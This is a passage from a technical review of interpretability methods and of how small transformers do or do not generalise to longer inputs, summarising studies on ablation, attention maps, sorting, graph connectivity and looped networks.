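Averages also become less reliable as inputs grow. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, then one shared constant for every later position, so the later part of a long prompt gets a cruder replacement. This could matter a great deal for a running count, because the average number of 1s in random bit strings is 10 after 20 bits and 50 after 100. A constant that is typical at one of those positions is very unusual at the other. Experimenters should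 compute averages separately for each length and position.

Zeroing an irrelevant component may also disrupt a relevant one several layers later, because every component reads from and writes to the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced network had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. *Path patching* limits the disruption by letting the changed activity reach only one chosen later component. As a further control, the experimenter can remove equally large random parts of the same layers. If this harms performance on long inputs just as much, the original result provides little information about the chosen component.

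Other heads may compensate when one is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which such backup heads replaced about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, removing a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9. How much the backups compensate might also depend on length, for example if a copying head can replace the map on two-hop loops but not on longer ones. Removing the likely backups together with the original component would reveal such compensation.

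Patching can have the opposite problem of activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which changing one part of a vector altered behaviour through a dormant pathway. Such a result shows that an experimenter can control the answer, but not that the network normally uses that pathway to compute it.

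Erasing every token of one type removes more tokens from longer inputs. To control for this, an experimenter can erase the same number of tokens at every length, or compare the result with that of erasing equally many irrelevant tokens. One way to keep the number constant is to erase one token at a time, at a fixed distance from the end.

### Different attention, same answers

Attention maps and probes leave the network unchanged, so they avoid these hazards but can't show what its answer depends on. A study of bracket matching shows that an attention map may reveal little.

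In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "[()]". The strings had two types of bracket, up to four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 symbols. To predict a closing bracket, a network needs the type of the last unmatched opening bracket. The textbook method keeps a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. An attention head that followed this method would attend to the last unmatched opening bracket.

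The two-layer networks, with one head per layer, predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly on strings like those in training. Most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack, and the patterns varied greatly between networks. Wen and colleagues measured the difference between two attention maps by summing the squared differences between their weights. Across 40 random starting points, the average difference on one 16-bracket string was 2.20 with position signals and 2.27 without them. Random attention maps would differ by 2.85. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to encode only bracket type and depth, the average fell to 0.24.

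They also proved that a network can solve the task at any length with a second layer that attends equally to every token. Suppose the first layer has marked each bracket with its type and depth. In "[()", the vectors for "(" and ")" can cancel, which leaves only "[" in the average, so the next closing bracket must be "]". Every matched pair can cancel like this, so the average retains only the brackets that are still open. A rescaling step corrects for averaging over more tokens in longer strings. The second layer's attention map would be uniform on every string, so it would not show how the brackets are nested.

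In this example, the information about nesting is in the vectors. Wen and colleagues prove that inspecting any single weight matrix can mislead as well. An experimenter can take a sufficiently large random transformer and, just by setting some weights to zero, produce two networks that compute different functions but have the same weights in any one chosen matrix. The proof doesn't show that training produces such networks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't rule out understanding a network by studying how its parts work together.

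Cancellation was a better guide to performance on long strings. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy tended to be lower when matched pairs failed to cancel. The researchers then changed the training so that adding matched brackets before a string would leave the network's predictions unchanged. After this change, matched pairs cancelled more completely and accuracy on long strings improved.

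### Switching maze connections on and off

A probe can show that a network represents a quantity without showing which activity to change. Earlier researchers had trouble altering maze-solving transformers with directions from linear probes. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, explain why and report interventions that worked.

Their transformers read a maze as a shuffled list of connections, each a pair of neighbouring squares followed by a semicolon. A start and a target follow the list, and the network has to write the path between them. The researchers trained the networks on 5×5 and 6×6 mazes and studied two six-layer networks. One used learned position signals and solved 96.6% of mazes, and the other used rotary encoding and solved 94.3%.

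Some first-layer heads attend from each semicolon to the two squares just before it, which may record that a connection exists. In the network with learned positions, after position 100 these heads attend 5 and 7 tokens back instead of 1 and 3, to the squares of the previous connection. An attention map from the beginning of the prompt would not show this change.

Spies and colleagues used *sparse autoencoders* to find out what the networks encode at the semicolons. These are networks that learn to describe another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The rotary network represented each connection with one feature. The other network used two features per connection, one specific to that connection and a general one that appeared at semicolons. Shifting the activity along a single probe direction would affect both features at once, which may be why earlier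 interventions failed.

The researchers then tested whether the networks use these features. They switched a connection on by raising its feature to a high value at every semicolon, or off by setting it to zero, and checked whether the path changed as it would in the altered maze. They ran 200 examples for each connection. Editing the rotary network's features often changed its path in the expected way, so the features influence how it solves mazes. This is much stronger evidence for a map than a probe alone, although it doesn't show how the network searches the map for a path.

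Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. But adding a connection was also a stronger intervention. It changed the activity at every semicolon, while removing one usually changed it at only one semicolon, because the feature was already at zero elsewhere. The original squares also remained in the prompt, so later heads could perhaps still find a removed connection there.

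In the network with learned positions, every attempt to remove a connection failed because the test mazes had more connections than any in training. The network couldn't solve inputs that long even before the intervention. Without checking its normal performance at that length, one might have concluded that the features don't matter.

In 35% of cases, however, the same network could handle an extra connection when the researchers added it through the network's features, without making the prompt longer. The limit on maze size therefore seems to come at least partly from unfamiliar positions in the text, not only from the number of connections the network can represent.

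### Extracting short programs

Ablation usually identifies components that matter at particular positions in a particular kind of prompt, but a rule for longer inputs has to define what happens at any position. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extract such rules from small transformers as short programs.

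RASP is a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. One operation selects earlier positions and combines their values, like an attention head, and another transforms the value at each position separately, like a feedforward block. Huang and colleagues translate a trained network into a version of RASP by writing a line for each route information can take through the network.

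The translation is exact only if a fixed multiplier can replace *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales each vector according to its own size. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the translated program has 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then remove lines that have little effect on the output and replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "select the previous token". They accept a program if it gives the same output as the network at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs. The program for the most frequent character shrinks to three lines, which calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share.

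A program can copy a string without repeated tokens in two main steps. First, it records at each position which token came just before. Then, to write the next token, it finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. For example, after writing "b" while copying "a b c", it finds the "c", because the token recorded there is "b". These instructions work at any length, whereas an ordinary circuit would need a separate connection to every position where the answer might be.

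Another program handles one type of bracket, nested at most four levels deep. It spreads its attention evenly and compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. A closing bracket is allowed if there are more opening brackets than closing ones, and the string may end when the numbers are equal. So the uniform attention that Wen and colleagues described in theory also occurs in a trained network, though on a simpler task.

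Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They kept the best network for each task and, for some tasks, others that generalised less well.

| Type of task | Generalised and yielded a program | Generalised but yielded none | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 17 formal languages | 9 | 5 | 3 |

The algorithmic tasks that failed were parity, addition and copying strings with many repeated symbols. The five networks that generalised without yielding a program depended on normal layer normalisation, so a failure to extract a program may be due to a limitation of the extraction method.

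The relationship was also weaker when the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two networks yielded programs although none reached 90% accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. On a harder copying task, all ten generalised but only seven yielded programs. A short program is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for length generalisation by these criteria.

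A local rule can also be a short program. "Copy the name three tokens back" takes very little code, and a network that always followed it would match that program even when it gave wrong answers on long loops. The researchers compare a program's output with the network's, not with the correct answer, so finding out whether the rule is local requires reading the program.

Some networks may have a simple rule that applies only at their training lengths. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed at longer lengths, and looked for programs that had to match them only within the training range. They could simplify three of the six this way. The resulting programs couldn't explain the failures, because they stopped matching the networks on longer inputs, where layer normalisation began to matter. The other three networks were too complex to simplify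 even at lengths where their answers were almost always right.

Each network in the experiments had at most four layers and was trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, but they suggest that it might contain short programs for individual tasks. The copying program has the same structure as the *induction heads* that other researchers have found in language models. These heads look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

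## What decides which rule is learned

Networks with the same design and training data can learn different rules, and their accuracy at the training length may not reveal the difference. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. The networks they compared differed only in their random starting weights, and all of them sorted these lists perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some networks still got every list right, while others got almost none. Only the networks that needed the second layer could sort much longer lists.

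### Two ways to sort a list

Each list contains distinct whole numbers from 1 to 256 in random order. After a separator, the network writes them from smallest to largest, so after writing 40 it has to find the smallest number in the list that is above 40. The network has one attention head per layer and no position signal. Each network trained on about 246 million random lists.

One attention layer is enough for this task, and Gatmiry and colleagues use the term *single-stage* for a network that relies on only one. After such a network writes 40, its attention head puts most of its weight on the next number but also some on several slightly larger ones. In lists of 16, an average of 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the weight. The network sometimes answers correctly even when the head gives the most weight to the wrong number, so the feedforward blocks probably pick the right number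 out of the mixture.

A *two-stage* network attends more narrowly, to about 1.5 numbers in each layer. The first layer's head attends most to the right number about 86% of the time, and the second layer's head does so about 99.5% of the time. The researchers forced the first head to attend to a chosen number while the network was finding the successor of 250. The second head then usually attended most to a number between 250 and the chosen one. The first layer therefore seems to supply an upper limit, which leaves the second with fewer numbers to search.

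This pattern does not hold when the limit is only slightly above the current number, as it usually would be in very long lists. At those steps the first layer can often find the next number by itself. After their second attention layer was removed, most two-stage networks still got every step right when the next number was one higher, although they failed on whole lists. In another experiment, redirecting the first layer's direct influence on the output towards a different number often changed the answer when the next number was one higher, but almost never when it was 20 higher.

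### Crowding instead of length

If a list has $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}.$$

With 256 possible numbers, the average gap between successive numbers in sorted order is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. In a list of 256, every gap is 1.

Single-stage networks struggle with longer lists because the numbers in them are closer together, not because of the length itself. They also fail on short lists of consecutive numbers, such as 101 to 116 in shuffled order, which two-stage networks sort correctly.

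A single small gap doesn't cause the failure either. The next number is exactly one higher in $K/N$ of all steps, which is one in 16 at the training length and half at length 128. About 63% of the training lists contain at least one such pair of consecutive numbers, and single-stage networks sort them without trouble. But training lists rarely contain many numbers close together. A random list of 16 consists entirely of consecutive numbers only once in about $4 \times 10^{22}$ lists.

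The attention measurements fit this explanation. In a crowded list, many numbers lie just above the current one, and a head that cannot separate them mixes them. At eight times the training length, the first head of a single-stage network gave more than 4% of its attention weight to each of 8.7 numbers on average, compared with 3.1 in a two-stage network.

Training on longer lists exposes a network to more crowding. In experiments by Gatmiry and colleagues, single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 made 89% of the steps correctly on fully consecutive lists of that length, and those trained on lists of 64 made 100% correctly. But longer training lists contain fewer large gaps. Each network handled gaps up to a certain size but failed abruptly on larger ones, and this limit shrank as the training lists grew. A network trained on long lists could therefore fail on a much shorter list.

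Two-stage networks also need long enough training lists. When the training lists had only four numbers, some did better than others on long lists, but none sorted them perfectly. With training lists of 16 or more numbers, every two-stage network sorted even the longest lists almost without error.

### Starting weights and spare capacity

Gatmiry and colleagues could choose which solution a network would learn by changing its starting weights. They used numbers up to 128 and trained 100 networks in each condition. When the random starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 in both layers, 26% of the networks learned the two-stage solution. Raising the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to 0%.

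A plausible reason is that a layer with larger weights receives larger updates early in training and becomes useful sooner. Once the first layer can sort by itself, using the second does little to reduce the error further. In single-stage networks, the second head almost never attends to the number the network is about to output, as one would expect if training had never put that head to use.

Networks also use the second layer more often when the task is hard for one layer. With 64 possible numbers, nearly all networks were single-stage, while with 512 most were two-stage. Wider networks were less likely to be two-stage. Every network became two-stage with vectors of 32 numbers at each position, and none did with vectors of 80. Starting weights mattered in permutation tracking too, where pretraining on text shifted some networks towards a different algorithm. Training on progressively longer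 lists had no clear effect there.

When the researchers gave each layer two attention heads, every network could sort longer lists, including single-stage networks and networks with only one layer. The failure on longer lists therefore comes from relying on a single head, and using a second layer is only one way to avoid it. Like the two-layer networks, four-layer networks with one head per layer failed on long lists when they relied on the first attention layer alone and succeeded otherwise.

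### The opposite result for finding a minimum

Gatmiry and colleagues tested whether solutions with more stages generalise better, as sorting might suggest, using two related tasks that one attention layer can also perform.

In one task, the network had to name the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, with repeats allowed. Again, some networks used the second attention layer and others did not, but here the networks that did not use it (single-stage networks) did better on longer lists. Two-stage networks made errors when many numbers were close to the minimum. Such lists are rare at the training length, where the two smallest numbers are about 240 apart on average, but with 256 numbers they are only about 16 apart.

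Single-layer networks had more trouble with repeated numbers. As in the flip-flop task, competing tokens draw attention away from the right one. For the minimum to receive more weight than $n$ copies of the next smallest number combined, its attention score must be higher by more than $\ln n$, or about 2.1 for eight copies. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps produce this gap, but on longer lists this matters less than the ability to handle values near the minimum.

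The other task was to pay an amount by repeatedly using the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 5 and 12 and an amount of 17, the remainders are 5 and 0. As in sorting, networks that depended more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the relationship was weaker and the networks did not split into two clear groups.

The number of attention layers a network uses therefore doesn't predict whether it will generalise to longer inputs. It is more useful to look at which inputs its solution gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common as length increases.

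### Learning one length or many

Training data can favour a rule that works at only one length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* compares how much data a network needs to learn a task at a single length and across a range of lengths. One task was modular addition. Modulo 5, the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 has running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0.

The researchers compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 training runs succeeded. The study took more than 200,000 runs.

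In one format, the transformer read the whole list and then wrote out all the running totals. It needed only about 30 examples to learn lists of exactly five numbers, and about 30 to learn lists of exactly ten. Learning all lengths from two to ten together took about 1,100. The researchers compare these requirements with a *sharing factor*,

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}},$$

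where $N_n$ is the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}$ is the number needed to learn every length up to $L$ together. A factor above 1 means that examples of one length help with another. For the transformer in this format, $\kappa$ was 0.28, so training nine separate networks would have taken less than a third as much data as training one.

The transformer's sharing factor was also around 1 or lower in the other two formats. Recurrent networks had factors well above 1 unless they had to write out the totals after the list. Across the experiments, the factor was high when models succeeded on lengths beyond the training range and low when they failed.

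The researchers conclude that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, and that these solutions compete for capacity when the network writes out totals. Their evidence, a ratio of training-set sizes, is indirect because the mixed-length task may also require a harder rule. If every list has five numbers, the next number to add is always the same distance back from the total the network has just written. An attention head can therefore copy from a fixed distance, much as a copying rule completes a two-hop loop. When lengths vary, this distance varies too, and the network must track which number comes next. A single solution for all lengths could therefore need more data than nine fixed-distance rules, even if those rules did not compete.

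Both explanations support varying the lengths of training sequences. If every sequence has the same length, the model can lower its loss with a fixed-distance rule that fails at every other length. Content may matter too, since Baumgartner and colleagues credit the foraging model's map to training on exploratory walks rather than goal-directed paths.

### Examples beyond the network's depth

Adding longer examples can also push a network towards a worse rule. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the network receives the connections of a graph and must predict, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joins them.

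A two-layer transformer was trained on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of a direct connection. It was almost perfect on new graphs of this kind, even though a graph counted as correct only if the model was right about every pair. But it failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. It also failed on graphs made of two separate groups of ten nodes, in which every node was directly connected to all the others in its group.

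Raising a table to a power can solve this task exactly. Let $A$ be a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are directly connected and a 1 for each node paired with itself. An entry of $A^k$ is above zero exactly when its two nodes are at most $k$ connections apart. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each attention layer multiplies together three copies of the previous layer's output, so the distance it covers triples with each layer and reaches $3^L$ after $L$ layers. They also proved that no choice of non-negative weights works for every graph with distances of $3^L + 1$.

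The two ends of a ten-node chain are nine connections apart, just within the reach of two layers. Any two nodes in a fully connected group are one connection apart. So the network did not fail because it had too few layers.

Instead, the network relied partly on how many neighbours each node has. In a random graph, nodes with many neighbours usually belong to the same large connected part, so a path probably joins them. But in the two fully connected groups, every node has nine neighbours, so the rule would wrongly predict paths between the groups. It also can't tell the two chains apart, because both have the same pattern of neighbours. This is a local rule, but it fails on certain graph shapes rather than on long inputs.

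The mathematics explains why training would favour such a rule. If relabelling the nodes doesn't change how the network works, the weights in each layer have the form

$$W = P \otimes I + Q \otimes J,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $\otimes$ places a scaled copy of $I$ or $J$ in each block of $W$. The part with $I$ passes information only between neighbours and can carry out the exact method. The part with $J$ adds up information from all nodes and can only produce totals such as neighbour counts.

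If two connected nodes in a training graph are 12 steps apart, a two-layer network can't reach from one to the other, however good $P$ is, so only the neighbour-count part can raise the score for that pair. In disconnected graphs, training penalises the neighbour-count part because it joins nodes that have no path between them. This penalty dominates and $Q$ shrinks to zero if nearly all training graphs are within the network's reach, but $Q$ grows if many are beyond it.

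Ye and colleagues tested this by removing every training graph with a distance above nine. The same two-layer transformer then learned to handle the two chains and did better on the fully connected groups. In the simplified transformer, a small share of graphs beyond the network's reach did no harm. Removing too many graphs did, however. A one-layer network with a reach of three failed on longer chains if it trained only on distances up to two. Training worked best when the distances went up to the network's limit but not beyond it.

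In the sorting experiments, training on longer lists removed a weakness of single-stage networks. In the graph experiments, longer examples helped only when the network was deep enough to solve them properly. The proofs apply only to the simplified transformer with non-negative weights. For the ordinary transformer, the evidence is that changing the data changed its behaviour as the theory predicted.

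### Writing out the steps

Liu and colleagues (2022) trained some transformers to write out the state after each symbol, a method known as a *scratchpad*. Unlike the others, these transformers did not fail on longer parity strings.

When the network writes out each state, it needs only the last state it wrote and the next symbol to find the next state. In the parity task, there are only four combinations of state and symbol, and training covers all of them thousands of times. The network never has to convert a large count into odd or even, so unfamiliar counts don't cause errors. A rule that looks at only two tokens is now right at every length, because the written state already sums up everything before it.

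This works only if the network can find the right two tokens. Liu and colleagues had the network write each state as it read the sequence, so the last state was always close to the next symbol. In the addition experiments in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, the totals came after the whole list, and the network had to look back for the next number. It learned a shortcut for this lookup, so its additions could be correct even though its method of finding the next number worked only for familiar lengths. This format had the lowest sharing factor, and the transformer's solutions failed beyond the training range.

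Written totals still greatly reduced the training data needed. For lists of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, the transformer needed about 1,700 examples when it received its own earlier totals as input, and about 2 million when it had to give a total at each number without them. Intermediate steps can therefore make a task far easier to learn without making the solution general, as GPT-3's written-out multiplications also showed.

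### Reusing the same layers

A *looped transformer* runs the same block of layers several times before it answers. It can use more loops for longer inputs without any new weights, so the depth limit of an ordinary transformer no longer applies. The construction by Merrill and Sabharwal has this form. In many looped transformers each loop also receives the original input again:

$$H_k = F(H_{k-1} + E(x)),$$

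where $H_k$ is the network's activity after loop $k$, $F$ is the shared block and $E(x)$ is the input.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested how far beyond their training lengths such networks still work. In the task, five people each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of people swap balls, and the network has to predict who ends up with which colour. The network trained on 2 to 10 swaps with only the final answer as a target, and used as many loops as there were swaps. The table gives the share of inputs on which all five colours were right, averaged over three networks. All of these networks scored 100% on 2 to 10 swaps.

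| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, looped | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Seven separate layers | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Twelve wider separate layers | 38.1% | 0.0% |

The network with seven separate layers used about as much computation in training as the one-layer looped network, so the looped network's advantage came from reusing its weights. But at 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped networks' accuracy was close to chance.

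The one-layer looped network's individual steps must have become less reliable as inputs grew, because a constant error rate can't explain such a steep fall. The network was right 90.6% of the time at around 15 swaps, so if its error rate per swap had stayed the same, it would still have been right about 82% of the time at 30 swaps.

Running more loops than swaps helped a little. In one network, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but three times as many loops gave only 24.4%. No number of loops helped on 40 to 80 swaps.

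#### Conditions on the input

The results in the table depend on each swap being a single token, which is an unusually convenient input. When Jung and colleagues wrote the swaps as short sentences instead, the one-layer looped network with no position signal failed even on the training lengths. With a standard position signal, which gives each place in the sequence its own fixed pattern, the network learned 2 to 10 swaps perfectly but scored 0.3% on 11 to 19.

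The position signal also lowered accuracy when each swap was a single token, from 90.6% to 18.0% on 11 to 19 swaps. A signal that repeats every two swaps, so longer sequences contain no new positions, restored accuracy to 87.1%.

With a looped block of six layers, networks given the repeating signal averaged 27.3% on 20 to 40 swaps, compared with 19.3% for networks given no signal. But each condition had only three networks, and one without a signal scored 29.4%, so the difference may be due to chance. A signal that repeated every five swaps was much worse than none.

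Sentences are harder partly because the network has to work out who swaps with whom before it can update anything. Ordinary language always requires this kind of step, so the gains in the table may not carry over to language models with looped layers.

### Does each loop take one step?

A looped network that learned to take one step per loop could in principle handle longer problems by looping more often. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) looked for such steps in a task where the network follows a cycle of 16 nodes for up to 15 hops. The experiment examines how the network works but doesn't test how far it generalises, because training covered every number of hops in the tests.

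One experiment compared a block of four layers, looped eight times, with an ordinary transformer of 32 separate layers. At one learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, all five looped networks learned the task and none of the ordinary ones did. At a lower rate, four of the five ordinary networks learned it too.

The two kinds of network reached their answers differently. In the looped network, a probe could read successive nodes of the walk from successive loops. In the ordinary network, on a four-hop walk, the probe could not read any node beyond the start until the last few layers, where all four became readable almost together. The researchers also copied activity from a run with a different starting node into the looped network. When they did this after enough loops, the network finished the other run's walk, so its answer depends on the node it has reached.

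The number of hops per loop depended on how many loops the networks had. With 16 loops for eight hops, most networks took about one hop per loop, but with four loops they took several. Sesodia and colleagues also note that only the looped networks began with some of their weights at zero. Starting weights strongly affected the sorting networks, so this could explain part of the difference in how easily the two kinds of network learned. On cycles of 32 nodes, where going backwards can't shorten the walks, only one of three looped networks got past the first hop.

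A single network may use its loops differently on different inputs. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained a two-layer block to follow a path for eight hops in eight loops. The block advanced mainly one node per loop on some inputs and mainly two on others.

Wu and colleagues then froze the weights of a network trained with six loops and placed a small trainable layer in front of an extra seventh loop. One version of this layer made the extra loop move one node further 99.6% of the time, compared with 48.2% without the layer. Another version made the same frozen block move two nodes 98.2% of the time. The step a loop takes therefore depends on its input as well as on the shared weights. When the researchers repeated these steps using the added layers, accuracy fell quickly, to about 10% after eight mixed steps. Reusing weights allows a network to learn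 a repeatable step, but training only on final answers doesn't guarantee that it will.

### What fails at extreme lengths

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) shows how a repeatable step learned by looped networks breaks down. In the main task, the network is given a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "employer of" and "birthplace of", and must name the entity they lead to. The networks had no position signal and were trained on lists of up to 11 relations.

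In one design, the last position holds the current entity. Each loop attends to the next relation in the list, applies it, and overwrites the entity with the result. When the researchers inserted an entity from another run, the network applied the next relation in its own list to that entity, even beyond the 11th relation, which is past the training range.

To select the next relation, the network has to distinguish the relations it has used from those it hasn't. Liang and colleagues found a direction in the activity at each relation that separates the two. When they replaced the activity at the 14th relation with the activity found there after the relation has been used, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding the "unused" direction back restored it to 93.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

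Two things go wrong in longer inputs:

- The current entity becomes unreliable. With inputs of 30 tokens, the network made only 5.5% of the steps from the 12th to the 19th relation correctly. When the researchers replaced the activity at the last position with activity from a run on just the first 20 tokens, this rose to 83.6%. The relations at those steps were the same in both runs, so the extra text after them must have disturbed the network's record of the entity.
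- The marker for unused relations fades. The difference between used and unused relations stayed near 28 units up to the 15th relation, then fell to 16.1 at the 21st and 9.1 at the 23rd.

A second design stores each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it. In one test, the correct stored entity still ranked first 96.9% of the time after extra loops, but the average probability of the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Shifting the activity in a single direction raised that probability to 0.698. A probe can therefore read out the correct intermediate state even when the network can no longer build on it.

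Neither design appeared to correct mistakes well, so errors accumulate. If errors also become more likely as the stored state degrades, accuracy falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. That pattern fits the steep drop in the ball-swapping experiments.

### Long answers from short suffixes

Success beyond the training length can itself come from a shortcut. In another task used by Liang and colleagues, the network starts from a number $s_0$ and repeatedly computes

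$$s_k = (s_{k-1} x_k + 1) \bmod M,$$

where the input gives the multipliers $x_k$. If $M$ is 50 and the last two multipliers are 10 and 5, the result is $50s + 6$, which is 6 whatever $s$ was. A network could then ignore everything before those two multipliers. If $M$ is prime, multipliers other than zero can never erase the earlier state in this way.

Such erasure is more likely in longer inputs. If the multipliers were random numbers from 0 to 49, the starting number would have no effect on the answer in about 77% of inputs with 12 multipliers and about 99% of those with 30. A rule that uses only the end of the input could therefore look better as inputs get longer, whereas copying looks worse in longer grid walks.

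The first looped design generalised to longer inputs for all five composite values of $M$ but only one of the three primes, 11. With $M = 50$, the researchers could barely read the early intermediate numbers from the network's activity, and the correct sequence became clear only near the last few steps. With $M = 11$, where nothing can be forgotten, they could read much more of the sequence.
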